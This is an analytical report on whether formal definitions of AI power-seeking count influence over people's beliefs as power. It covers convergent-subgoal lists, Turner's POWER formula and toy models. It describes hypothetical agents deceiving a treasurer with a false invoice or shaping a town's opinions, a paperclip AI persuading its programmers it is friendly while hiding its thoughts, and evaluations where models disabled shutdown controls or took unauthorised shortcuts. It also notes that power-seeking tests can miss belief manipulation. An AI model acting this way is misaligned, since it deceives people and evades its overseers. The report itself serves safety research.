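# Does influence over people's beliefs count as power under formal definitions of power-seeking?

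## The question and the concepts it needs

In AI safety research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or protects the ability to bring about outcomes. Typical examples are a system copying itself to another server, hoarding computing time, or disabling its off switch. Researchers worry about power-seeking because power helps with almost any aim, so a system might seek it even if nobody intended it to and its aim sounded harmless. Several researchers have written formal definitions that state mathematically when an agent has power and when it is seeking more. This report is about how those definitions treat belief influence, which is an agent's ability to change what a person believes, regardless of what the person then does.

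Two hypothetical AI agents can only send text messages. The first wants money in an account it controls, so it spends some weeks persuading a company's treasurer, who can make the transfer, that an invoice is genuine. The second writes to the people of a town and wants only for them to believe that their mayor is honest. It does not care whether the mayor is in fact honest, whether they re-elect the mayor, or whether they vote at all.

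Most people would probably say that the treasurer's correspondent is seeking power, since money buys so many other things. But the agent gets the money only at the end, and it is less obvious what to say about the weeks before, when all it had acquired was a treasurer who believed it. The town's correspondent is a harder case, because an agent that can settle what a whole town thinks of its mayor looks powerful in the ordinary sense, yet it may not be accumulating anything and has no plans for the town once the town agrees with it.

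Goals like the second agent's are easy to write down. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) represents a listener's belief as a number between 0 and 1 and scores a persuader by the belief at the end of the conversation minus the belief at the start. If a resident's belief in the mayor's honesty moves from 0.3 to 0.8, the persuader scores 0.5, whatever she does afterward. The paper adds a second score for whether the persuader avoided a list of objectionable tactics, because the first doesn't measure how the belief was changed. AI systems also have the ability to change beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports this result in its title and warns that power could flow to whoever deploys such systems, or to the companies that supply them. The definitions examined here concern the power of the agent itself, not the power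 of those people and companies.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the definitions use concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect numerical rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A state describes how things stand at a given moment. For the agent writing to the treasurer, it might record the balance of the account, whether the agent is still running, and perhaps how far the treasurer believes the story about the invoice. The modeller chooses which facts a state records, a choice called the state description, and may leave the treasurer's belief out.

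For both agents, an action is a message. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as a mapping from states to actions. The reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning numbers to states. The first agent's reward rises with the bank balance, and the second's rises with the share of residents who think the mayor is honest. "Reward" is just the model's way of ranking how things might go, and it need not involve paying the agent.

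The last concept is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the model multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. It can determine whether an agent does better to win someone's trust before making a request. Suppose a transfer is worth 100 to the first agent. If it asks the treasurer immediately, it has a 10 percent chance of success, for an expected value of 10. If it first spends ten steps gaining her confidence, the chance rises to 60 percent. Even if her susceptibility stays the same, the better choice depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, waiting is worth about 21, so the agent does better to wait. With a factor of 0.8, waiting is worth only about 6, so it does better to ask immediately.

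A basic MDP fits people awkwardly because it assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world. An agent can check its bank balance, but it sees only a treasurer's replies, not her beliefs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the hidden state of the world from what the agent observes and notes that researchers often assume the two are the same for simplicity. When an MDP includes a person's beliefs at all, it normally treats them as something the agent can observe directly.

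### Goals and the traces they leave

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. The agent that writes to the treasurer wants her belief instrumentally, because the belief would be of no use if the money came without it. The agent that writes to the town has the residents' belief as its final goal.

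Some instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that we can expect an agent to pursue them without knowing its final goal. These are usually called convergent instrumental goals, and the best-known statement of the idea is in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. Staying in operation is the plainest example, since a switched-off agent can rarely do much for any goal. Of the proposed convergent goals, power has drawn the most attention. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many of the others, such as resources and information, count as power because each makes an agent better able to get what it wants.

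We can also infer an agent's goals from the means it uses. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a forum much used by AI safety researchers, describes a hypothetical traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She can tell that somebody built them for a purpose, because moving energy efficiently would serve many purposes, even though she cannot tell whether the builders were making cars or computers. Similarly, an instrumental signature is behaviour, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, that would reveal a goal through the means it requires. The signature need not identify the goal exactly. For a safety test, it may be enough to show that the agent has a goal that requires more power than its task does.

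The inference has limits even before people's beliefs come into it. The same article points out that a means that is better than nothing may not be the best one. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. So the fact that persuading people would help with a goal does not establish that an agent with that goal will persuade anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection. He says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that an agent will pursue something that would advance its goal therefore takes a separate argument. The objection is a good one, and it applies to gaining influence over a treasurer as much as to stealing money.

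Current tests look for familiar signs of power-seeking. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put language models in charge of a Linux machine and looked for five kinds of conduct: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, unauthorised changes to the environment, and concealment. Its corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent, depending on the model. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave models seven office-like tasks, each with a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or disabling a shutdown control. The models took such shortcuts 86 times in 1,680 runs. None of the seven shortcuts consists of changing somebody's mind. The *SysAdmin* categories come a little closer, since concealment includes deceptive communication about the agent's own actions, which can change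 people's beliefs. But praising a mayor to thousands of people, truthfully or falsely, would not fall under any of the five categories.

### Power, influence and what people want

This discussion has to distinguish two senses of "power". "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, and "power over" is the ability to affect what another person does, believes or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long dispute over which is basic. Some theorists treat power over people as one particular ability among others, while others think the two concepts are fundamentally different. *Power to and power over* (2012) argues that they are two aspects of a single concept.

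The formal literature has mostly started from "power to". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals", and their measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do across many possible reward functions. The basic definition does not involve a second person. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, instead begins with a person and an AI adviser. He measures the person's power by what she can still secure no matter what the adviser says, and the adviser's by how much it can change events from what would have happened without it. This difference matters for the agent that writes to the town, which plainly has power over the residents in the sense that it can change what they believe. But if it can change only that one opinion, it is much less clear that it can achieve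 a wide range of goals.

Having influence is also different from using it. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, takes an agent's power to be, at its core, the capacity to obtain what the agent might want, and discusses John Stuart Mill, who had power over his wife under Victorian law. Mill deplored this power and might have refused ever to use it, but he still had it because he would have got his way if he had wanted to. Similarly, an AI system that could persuade the treasurer to make a transfer has influence over her even when it isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

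Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to give the agent more power on average. By this definition, an agent can use influence without seeking any, and can even lose influence by using it. Suppose the residents have come to trust the second agent's newsletter, and the agent devotes six straight issues to the mayor's honesty. Opinion shifts, but many readers notice the newsletter's purpose and stop opening it. The agent has moved closer to its goal but has less influence than before.

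Changing what a person believes is also different from changing what she wants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give her the false belief that the site is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there. Or it might leave her beliefs about the site accurate but change her values, by pressing her into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. She may end up supporting the development either way. In a third case, the assistant changes neither her beliefs nor her values but drafts a public comment that fails to express them.

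They are concerned with harm to the user, so they ask whether beliefs are accurate and whether value judgments are authentic. Belief influence, as used here, is broader and includes persuading someone of a truth. Preference change is any change in what a person wants, as distinct from what she believes. In the mathematics, the boundary is sharp: a change of belief alters how someone pursues her goals, whereas a change of preference alters the goals themselves and, with them, the standard for judging whether she has lost anything. The boundary is not always sharp in life, where a person who learns how a factory treats its animals may change both her opinion of the factory and what she wants to eat. Oberman models only how much of the advice a person follows and leaves changes in what she wants to future work.

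### The dilemma

Someone might test an agent for power-seeking to rule out dangerous goals. The argument is that such goals call for power, so an agent that does not seek power probably has no such goal. One objection is that goals about people's beliefs are an exception, because an agent can achieve them by talk alone, without any power-seeking for the test to detect. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as power.

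If the definitions count influence over beliefs as power, goals about beliefs can leave an instrumental signature. The final goal of the agent that writes to the town is a change in opinion, and the ability to change opinions is a means to it. When the agent builds a readership or earns the residents' trust, it gains power under the definitions, and a tester who measured the right quantity could detect this. An agent that began with all the influence it needed might leave no signature, because it could use that influence without seeking more.

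If formal definitions of power-seeking do not count influence over beliefs as power, an agent can win people's trust and change their opinions and still pass a test based on those definitions. The agent might fail for another reason, such as seizing servers to send more messages or resisting shutdown before it has finished. But if it needs only conversation, passing the test does not show whether it is influencing people's beliefs.

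There may be no single answer for all the definitions, since they measure different things. Even under one definition, the answer can depend on how the situation is modeled. Suppose an agent sends messages to a town's residents to change what they think of the mayor. One competent person might model only the agent's servers, its funds and whether it is running, while another might also include each resident's opinion of the mayor. The campaign may change nothing in the first model, even if it succeeds completely.

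## Influence over people in the lists of convergent subgoals

Before researchers had formal definitions of power, they listed the subgoals an AI system would probably pursue. The best-known lists, by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, cover what a capable agent would seek as a means to almost any final goal. Neither list includes influence over people's beliefs, although both authors expect agents to use it.

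### What the lists contain

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Systems would try to understand their own workings, improve themselves, make their goals explicit and act as rational economic agents. They would protect their goals from modification and their internal measures of success from corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

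In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would try to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it could not play chess unplugged, and it would break into other machines to copy itself. Omohundro names space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources.

Bostrom lists five convergent goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, although filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their goals. Filing taxes is useful only because of a social arrangement, so Bostrom's idea doesn't restrict convergent goals to matter and energy,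 and he could have listed something like a good reputation.

Bostrom may have left out influence over people because his entries are so general. He says we can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values, but not which actions it will take to do so. Persuading a treasurer to release funds would be one such action. On that reading, the list already covers persuasion under resource acquisition, because the agent uses it to get money.

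### Where people's beliefs come in

In a later version of his list, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) writes that if others have resources, systems will have reason to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Influence over others is only one of several ways to get something else here. Under self-protection, he also expects systems to detect deception and defend themselves against manipulation, so an agent has a standing reason to guard against others' influence.

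Bostrom comes closer to treating other people's beliefs as valuable to an agent when he discusses exceptions to goal-content integrity. Suppose an agent wants to make a deal, but the other party suspects that it will break its word. The agent could make keeping its commitments one of its final goals and let the other party verify the change, which would give that party good reason to trust it. Bostrom calls this social signalling. Omohundro's lecture gives a harsher version, credited to Carl Shulman. In it, an agent gives itself a desire for retribution, even at its own expense, and reveals this so that others will believe its threats. In both cases the agent changes its own goals to change what someone else believes. Since Bostrom and Omohundro both list keeping one's goals as something agents want, they must think that other people's beliefs are sometimes worth more to an agent than keeping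 its goals.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the inclusion of goal-content integrity. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it still has, so instrumental rationality gives it no general reason to keep its goals. If that is right, goal-content integrity does not belong on the list, but the case for seeking trust is mostly unaffected, because an agent that wants a deal today needs the other party's trust today.

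Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) does name the ability to influence people, but as a capability, not a goal. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he includes social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The others are intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wants. Bostrom defines all six capabilities relative to other nearby agents.

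An agent that improves its own skill at persuasion is arguably pursuing cognitive enhancement, which is on Bostrom's 2012 list. Trust, however, depends on the other person. A new system may be very persuasive but have nobody's trust, while a clumsy one may have a great deal of it because people trust the company that sells it. So even if the list covers the skill, we still need to ask whether agents would generally want the trust.

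One informal list of subgoals does include influencing what people believe. Caplan (2016), an economist, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky says its subgoals would include improving itself, perfecting its technology, controlling resources, persuading its programmers that it is friendly, and hiding its real thoughts from them. Caplan agrees that the AI would have these subgoals, but rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The belief that the AI is friendly is about the AI itself, and is presumably useful because its programmers can switch it off or change it.

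### Is trust a convergent goal?

Bostrom calls something a convergent instrumental value if having it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an article on an AI alignment website, offers a shortcut for checking the range of goals. If a paperclip maximizer would want to follow a strategy that has nothing in particular to do with paperclips, then agents with many other goals would probably want to follow it too.

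Most particular beliefs are useful for only a few goals, so instilling them is usually not a convergent subgoal. The belief that an invoice is genuine helps an agent that wants the treasurer's money, and the belief that the mayor is honest mainly helps the mayor. General trust, meaning a person's readiness to believe what the agent tells her on many subjects, is useful for many more goals. A paperclip maximizer would benefit from the trust of the factory's owner, and a chess robot would benefit from its owner's trust because she would be less likely to unplug it and more likely to buy it chess books.

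Bostrom's own entries strengthen the case, because people's trust could help an AI system with all five. The people who run the system control its off switch, decide whether to retrain it, and own the money and computers it would need to improve itself or its tools. If those entries are useful for a wide range of goals, then so is the trust of the people who control access to them. This argument applies to honest agents as well as deceptive ones, because both do better if people believe them.

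It is harder to show that influence over people is useful across a wide range of situations. A self-replicating probe collecting material in an uninhabited galaxy can use energy and matter, but it has nobody to persuade. Bostrom's strongest claims about resource acquisition concern a superintelligence without significant rivals or opposition, which would hardly need anyone's good opinion even if people were around.

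Trust is also useless if the person who gives it controls nothing relevant. Bostrom notes that in formal models, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it, so information that could never affect a decision has no value. We can value trust in a similar way. Suppose the chess robot is in a museum whose visitors believe everything it tells them, but only the curator can reach the plug, and the curator never listens to visitors. Then the visitors' trust does nothing to keep the robot running.

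In those models, information never has negative value, but trying to win trust can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of achieving its goal alone, and winning over the treasurer would raise this to 70 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that her colleagues notice the attempt and shut the agent down, its overall chance of success falls to 49 percent. Persuasion can also take more time or resources than the alternatives. Arbital does not count a strategy as convergent if another would achieve more, and an agent that can log in to the company's account may not need to win over the treasurer.

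These failures don't disqualify trust, because Bostrom requires a subgoal to be useful in a wide range of situations, not all of them, and the subgoals he lists have exceptions too. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and one that arrives after its rivals have secured all the resources may have nowhere left to expand. Trust seems to qualify for agents that depend on people, as current AI systems do, but it becomes less useful as that dependence ends. Bostrom warns that an agent might cooperate while cooperation serves its goal and turn on people as soon as its situation changes, so its interest in their trust could end just as suddenly.

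### From the lists to "power"

Later authors often replace the lists with the single word "power". Joseph Carlsmith, in a report on AI risk that Tarsney quotes, writes that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". He infers that an agent that misbehaves in pursuit of a problematic objective will generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. Tarsney counts most of Omohundro's and Bostrom's entries as forms of power, but notes that their papers make little explicit use of the concept. He says one could argue that every plausible convergent goal is a form of power or contributes to it, though he does not argue this himself.

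This broader term can include influence over beliefs. An agent that has the treasurer's trust can do things it otherwise could not, so her trust gives it power even though neither list mentions trust. But the phrase "almost by definition" is a reason for caution, because if power is just whatever helps an agent achieve its objectives, then saying that agents have reason to seek power does not tell us which things they will seek. We would still have to work out whether a particular person's trust was useful, and the trust of the museum's visitors would still be of no use to the agent.

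The meaning of "power" also shifts during Carlsmith's argument. His point about usefulness concerns power to bring things about, but one premise of his argument for catastrophe, as Thorstad sets it out, is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans. An agent can gain energy or computing time without gaining power over anyone, but when it gains someone's trust it gets both kinds of power, because it can bring things about by affecting what that person believes. In this respect, influence over beliefs fits the argument better than most items on the original lists.

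### Could trust be a resource?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a mathematical model of resource acquisition, which Bensinger (2015) summarises in *From the MIRI Blog*. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent wants certain regions to be in certain states. At each step, the agent allocates its resources across the regions, and its actions there can use up resources or produce new ones. A highly capable agent will nearly always try to extract resources even from regions it is indifferent to, provided that the resources it gains are worth more to it than those it uses up in extracting them.

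The model also predicts that agents will trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than force or other means would. Suppose a company has computing time worth 100 to the agent. If persuading the company takes resources worth 30 and breaking in takes resources worth 60, the agent gains 70 by persuading and 40 by breaking in, so it will persuade. If breaking in takes only 20, the agent gains 80 that way, so it will break in.

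In that example, the resource is computing time, and persuasion is a way of extracting it. Trust itself could serve as a resource up to a point. An accurate report can produce trust, a large request may require it, and a broken promise uses it up. But an agent can't allocate trust freely across regions. It could collect energy in one region and use it in another, but the treasurer's trust only helps with what the treasurer can do, so the agent would first have to convert it into something like money. A modeller could add a separate stock of trust for each person, but would then need rules for how it grows and what it lets the agent do. Oberman's model, in which a person follows an adviser's messages to varying degrees, comes closer to providing such rules.

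The agent that wants a town to believe in its mayor's honesty fits the model more easily. The residents' opinions are the state of a region rather than a resource, and the agent wants that region to be in a particular state. In the model, it therefore has a reason to gather money and servers elsewhere if they would help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude that powerful agents will not leave humans alone unless the agents' goals place intrinsic value on the state of the regions humans occupy. This agent meets that condition, because it cares only about what the residents think, but it still has good reason to interfere with them. Such a goal protects people only if the agent wants them to stay as they are or to be in some other condition that is good for them.

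The model makes the case for resource acquisition more precise, but Tarsney points out that it relies on substantial assumptions about the agent's environment. It therefore gives limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Adding trust to the model would require more assumptions.

### How much power would agents seek?

Even if power would help most agents, they may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough of it to endanger humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would likely pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that many authors state the convergence thesis as Goal Realization,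 while the argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

One could argue for the stronger claim by predicting that developers will deploy misaligned agents, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment isn't enough. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but has little reason to overthrow anyone. The argument needs agents that care far too little about disempowering people, or that care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. Thorstad doubts that current arguments show that training will produce such agents. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds.

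That is weak evidence, since a model may act differently when it has a task to complete. In the office-like tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models did sometimes take the tempting shortcuts. But nothing in those tests came close to disempowering humanity, so they don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

Thorstad is also unpersuaded by Turner and colleagues' mathematical results, which show that, under certain conditions, most ways of rearranging rewards among states favour keeping options open, and so favour avoiding shutdown. He replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he is not likely to commit a crime against her just because there are many he could commit.

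He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that agents will tend to go there, even though it is practically much the same as shutdown. This is a serious problem for arguments that count options, and it could affect belief influence too, because a modeller could make persuasion look more powerful by dividing people's opinions into more states.

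The best reply to Thorstad is that a risk can be serious even if catastrophe is unlikely. Tarsney sets out the reasoning without endorsing all of it. If agents with most final goals tend to seek power, and developers find it hard to verify that training has removed this tendency, then developers can't be extremely confident before deployment that a new agent lacks it. With a very capable agent, even a small chance that the tendency remains might be unacceptable. This is a good reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how much power an agent would want, which is what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about. Tarsney does argue that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so the reply is strongest for those agents.

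The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is easier to make for influence over people than for money. Thorstad would not rob a bank for money, but he presumably wants people to believe him, and he can pursue that by telling the truth. An agent with ordinary scruples could do the same, although those scruples would still count against deceiving a treasurer with a false invoice. The further step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is no easier for influence than for money. Doctors and journalists want people to trust them, but hardly any want to rule the world. So an AI system's pursuit of trust is little evidence by itself that its goals are dangerous.

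An agent that works through people also needs them to keep some power. Thorstad mentions an argument that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. The agent writing to the treasurer has a more specific reason for restraint. Her trust can get it money only while the company lets her make transfers, so it does better if she keeps that authority and uses it as the agent wishes. People might similarly keep every public office while an AI system determined what the officeholders believed. Whether humanity would then be disempowered depends on whether power belongs to the people who make the decisions or to the system that controls the beliefs they act on.

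## POWER when a person's beliefs are part of the model

POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, depends on an agent's options, which include any act it can get an officeholder to perform. If an agent can bring about a transfer by persuading the treasurer, the transfer adds to its POWER just as it would if the agent had the account password. The definition therefore doesn't exclude influence over beliefs. But persuading someone can raise the agent's POWER, lower it or leave it unchanged, and two very small models show why.

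### The formula

For a state s, the definition is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The discount factor is γ (gamma). R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to state s. V*(s), the optimal value, is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onward if it always took the best action for R. E is the average over many reward functions, each weighted by its probability under a reward distribution. The average measures how well the agent could do from the same starting point across different goals.

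Turner and colleagues began with the average of V*(s) and changed it in two ways. They subtracted R(s), because the agent can no longer affect the reward in its present state. They also multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ, because the average otherwise grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of r in every future step is worth γr + γ²r + γ³r and so on, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ), and the multiplication turns this back into r. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per step, and if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

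In the examples below, unless stated otherwise, each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that must stay in one state forever gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose among three permanent states gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4 because three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four gaps of equal average length. With n choices, the best draw averages n/(n + 1).

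An action is power-seeking compared with another if it leads to at least as much POWER on average. There is no threshold above which an agent counts as power-seeking.

### Trust as a means

Suppose the agent that writes to the treasurer first chooses whether to win her trust, which leads to state T, or leave her sceptical, which leads to state N. Three permanent outcomes are possible. In A, the company carries on as before. In B, the treasurer moves money into the agent's account, and in C she rents computers for it. The agent can reach all three outcomes from T but only A from N, because B and C need her cooperation.

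At T, the best plan is to go straight to the outcome with the highest reward and collect that reward forever, so V*(T) is R(T) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the highest of the three rewards. Subtracting R(T) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves the highest reward, which averages 3/4. At N, the same steps leave the reward of A, which averages 1/2. Because γ cancels out, these averages don't depend on how patient the agent is. Winning the treasurer's trust therefore seeks more POWER than leaving her sceptical.

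Her trust changes the agent's POWER only because of what she controls. If the agent finds her login details, its POWER is 3/4 whether she trusts it or not. If her colleagues overrule everything she does for it, its POWER is 1/2 either way.

An attempt to win her trust counts as power-seeking even if it fails, because the definition uses average POWER across the possible outcomes. Suppose a message has a 60 percent chance of winning her trust and otherwise leaves her sceptical. Sending it gives an expected POWER of 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for not trying.

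Whether winning her trust is optimal for the agent is a separate question. As γ approaches 1, the permanent outcome outweighs everything before it. For two-thirds of reward functions, B or C has the highest reward, and the agent needs her trust to get it. For the remaining third, A is best, and the agent can get it with or without her trust. The two routes to A differ only in whether the agent spends one step in T or in N, and T has the higher reward for half of these reward functions. So winning trust is optimal for 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 5/6, of reward functions.

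That share depends on how heavily the agent weights future reward. It is about 68 percent when γ is 0.5 and falls to one-half as γ approaches 0, because the agent then considers only whether T or N gives more reward. If the agent instead maximises its average reward over an endless future, the reward from any single step makes no difference. Winning trust is then among its best actions for every reward function, although leaving her sceptical is equally good whenever A is best.

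One might expect the agent's POWER to go up when it wins her trust, but for a very farsighted agent it hardly does. At the start, the agent can already reach A, B and C by way of T, so its POWER there approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. Winning her trust keeps it at about that level, and leaving her sceptical cuts it to 1/2. A tester who tracked the number over time and waited for it to climb would miss the power-seeking altogether. (For a more impatient agent the number does climb. With γ at 0.5, it goes from about 0.67 to 0.75.)

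None of this shows why the agent wants her trust. As Thorstad points out, seeking power in this sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity or save the whales. If B were the treasurer stopping a fraudulent payment, an agent trying to warn her would have the same POWER, 3/4.

The letters are also only labels, so every figure would be the same if T stood for having the key to a warehouse. In a review beneath Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), John Wentworth makes a related complaint that these models treat the state of the world as one undivided object, which makes it hard to talk about its parts or about several agents competing for them. Researchers have begun to extend POWER to several players, but here the treasurer is part of the agent's surroundings. The 3/4 therefore measures the agent's power to bring things about, and we have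 to add from outside the model that the agent has it through power over a person.

### What holds for "most" goals

The comparison between T and N would be worth less if it depended on choosing the uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, which starts from any reward distribution and considers every way of rearranging which states get which rewards. It applies if one state offers a copy of every option worth having at another. A copy here means that swapping states in pairs turns those options into part of the first state's options. The theorem says that the first state then has more POWER for "most" arrangements, whatever the discount factor, where "most" means only that at least as many arrangements favor the first state as favor the second.

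The treasurer's case meets the condition because swapping T and N turns the route from N to A into the route from T to A, and T has two further routes. By a companion theorem with somewhat stricter conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. For example, if the reward is 1 in state N and 0 elsewhere, it is best to leave the treasurer sceptical. If the rewards of T and N are swapped, it is best to win her trust.

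Turner illustrates the theorem with an example about goodwill. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he imagines someone who is about to go shopping and can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you". Anything the caller could do after the insult is also possible after the friendly call, and the friend may offer to drive as well. Keeping the friendship therefore counts as seeking power under the formal measure. The friend's goodwill is an attitude in someone else's mind, so Turner, the measure's main author, evidently thinks the measure applies to more than money and machines.

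Turner also admits that the matching condition is easy to violate. Real trust seldom leaves every other option exactly as it was. For instance, a treasurer who trusts the agent may expect a reply to each of her emails, so the route from T to A would no longer match the route from N to A step for step. He suspects that a near match supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximise average reward, because only the states or cycles of states where the agent could end up have to match.

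The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally and, as is usual in an MDP, sees the whole state of the world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimal behaviour and find similar tendencies in a range of other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. In 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. That is a strong reason not to use the theorems to predict how trained systems will behave, but a weaker objection to using POWER to describe what a system could do if it tried.

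### An opinion as the goal

In the next example, one resident of the town is undecided about whether the mayor is honest (state W). An agent can wait in this state for as long as it likes, or it can permanently convince her that the mayor is honest (state b1) or dishonest (state b0).

While it waits, the agent can choose among three permanent states, including W, so its POWER is 3/4 at every discount factor. No state in this model could have more. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average of the highest reward in any state, and that a state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. After either conversion, the agent can reach only one state, so its POWER is 1/2.

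Suppose the agent's final goal is b1, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 in the others. Converting the resident immediately is worth γ/(1 − γ), and each step of delay multiplies that by γ, so the agent converts her at once. This achieves its goal but lowers its POWER from 3/4 to 1/2. Under the definition, waiting would have been more POWER-seeking. POWER reflects the influence an agent holds, and it can fall when the agent uses that influence irrevocably.

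The agent's POWER falls, even though it has decided what the resident will think for the rest of her life, because influence can be used up, as with the newsletter that lost its readers. Turner's blog post describes a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. The clown seeks POWER by taking the money, then loses that POWER by burning it. The agent that converts the resident also gives up POWER, although it gets what it wanted in exchange. This result is a problem only if someone takes a fall in POWER as a sign that the agent is harmless.

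POWER can also drop when the agent gains money. When the treasurer trusts the agent and makes the transfer, the agent moves from T to B, and its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2 because B is permanent in that model. In a more detailed model, the agent could spend the money to reach other states from B, so the drop would shrink or disappear. A resident's settled opinion about a mayor would usually lead to fewer other states, unless the resident then did things that the agent could use.

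It is also not unusual for an agent to do best by giving up POWER. For two-thirds of reward functions in the resident's case, one of the two conversions is better than waiting. In another example, from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. On AXRP, Turner compares this to a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. She could take the time to upgrade her teleporter to reach that spot too, but for most destinations she would do better to leave now. An agent that wants to change one opinion, and already can, has just as little reason to build wider influence.

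The loss comes from averaging over goals that the agent doesn't have. If we put all the probability on its actual reward function, its POWER is 1 both while it waits and after it has converted the resident. The theorem's count of reward functions also favors waiting only because of goals the agent doesn't have. There are three ways to place a single reward of 1 among the three states. Waiting has more POWER than b1 if the reward is at W or b0, and the two are equal if it is at b1, which is the agent's actual goal.

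The result changes if the resident ignores the agent at first, so that it has to earn its influence. The agent can either build a readership that includes her, which leads to W, or accept being ignored forever. POWER is 3/4 at W and 1/2 if she ignores it, so building the readership seeks more POWER. An agent that wants her to think the mayor is honest will seek POWER in this way and then give it up at the next step. As γ approaches 1, building the readership is best for three-quarters of all reward functions, because it can lead to three of the four permanent states. A goal about beliefs can therefore lead to power-seeking, but a tester who arrived after the agent had built its readership would see only the later loss of POWER.

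### When opinions can change back

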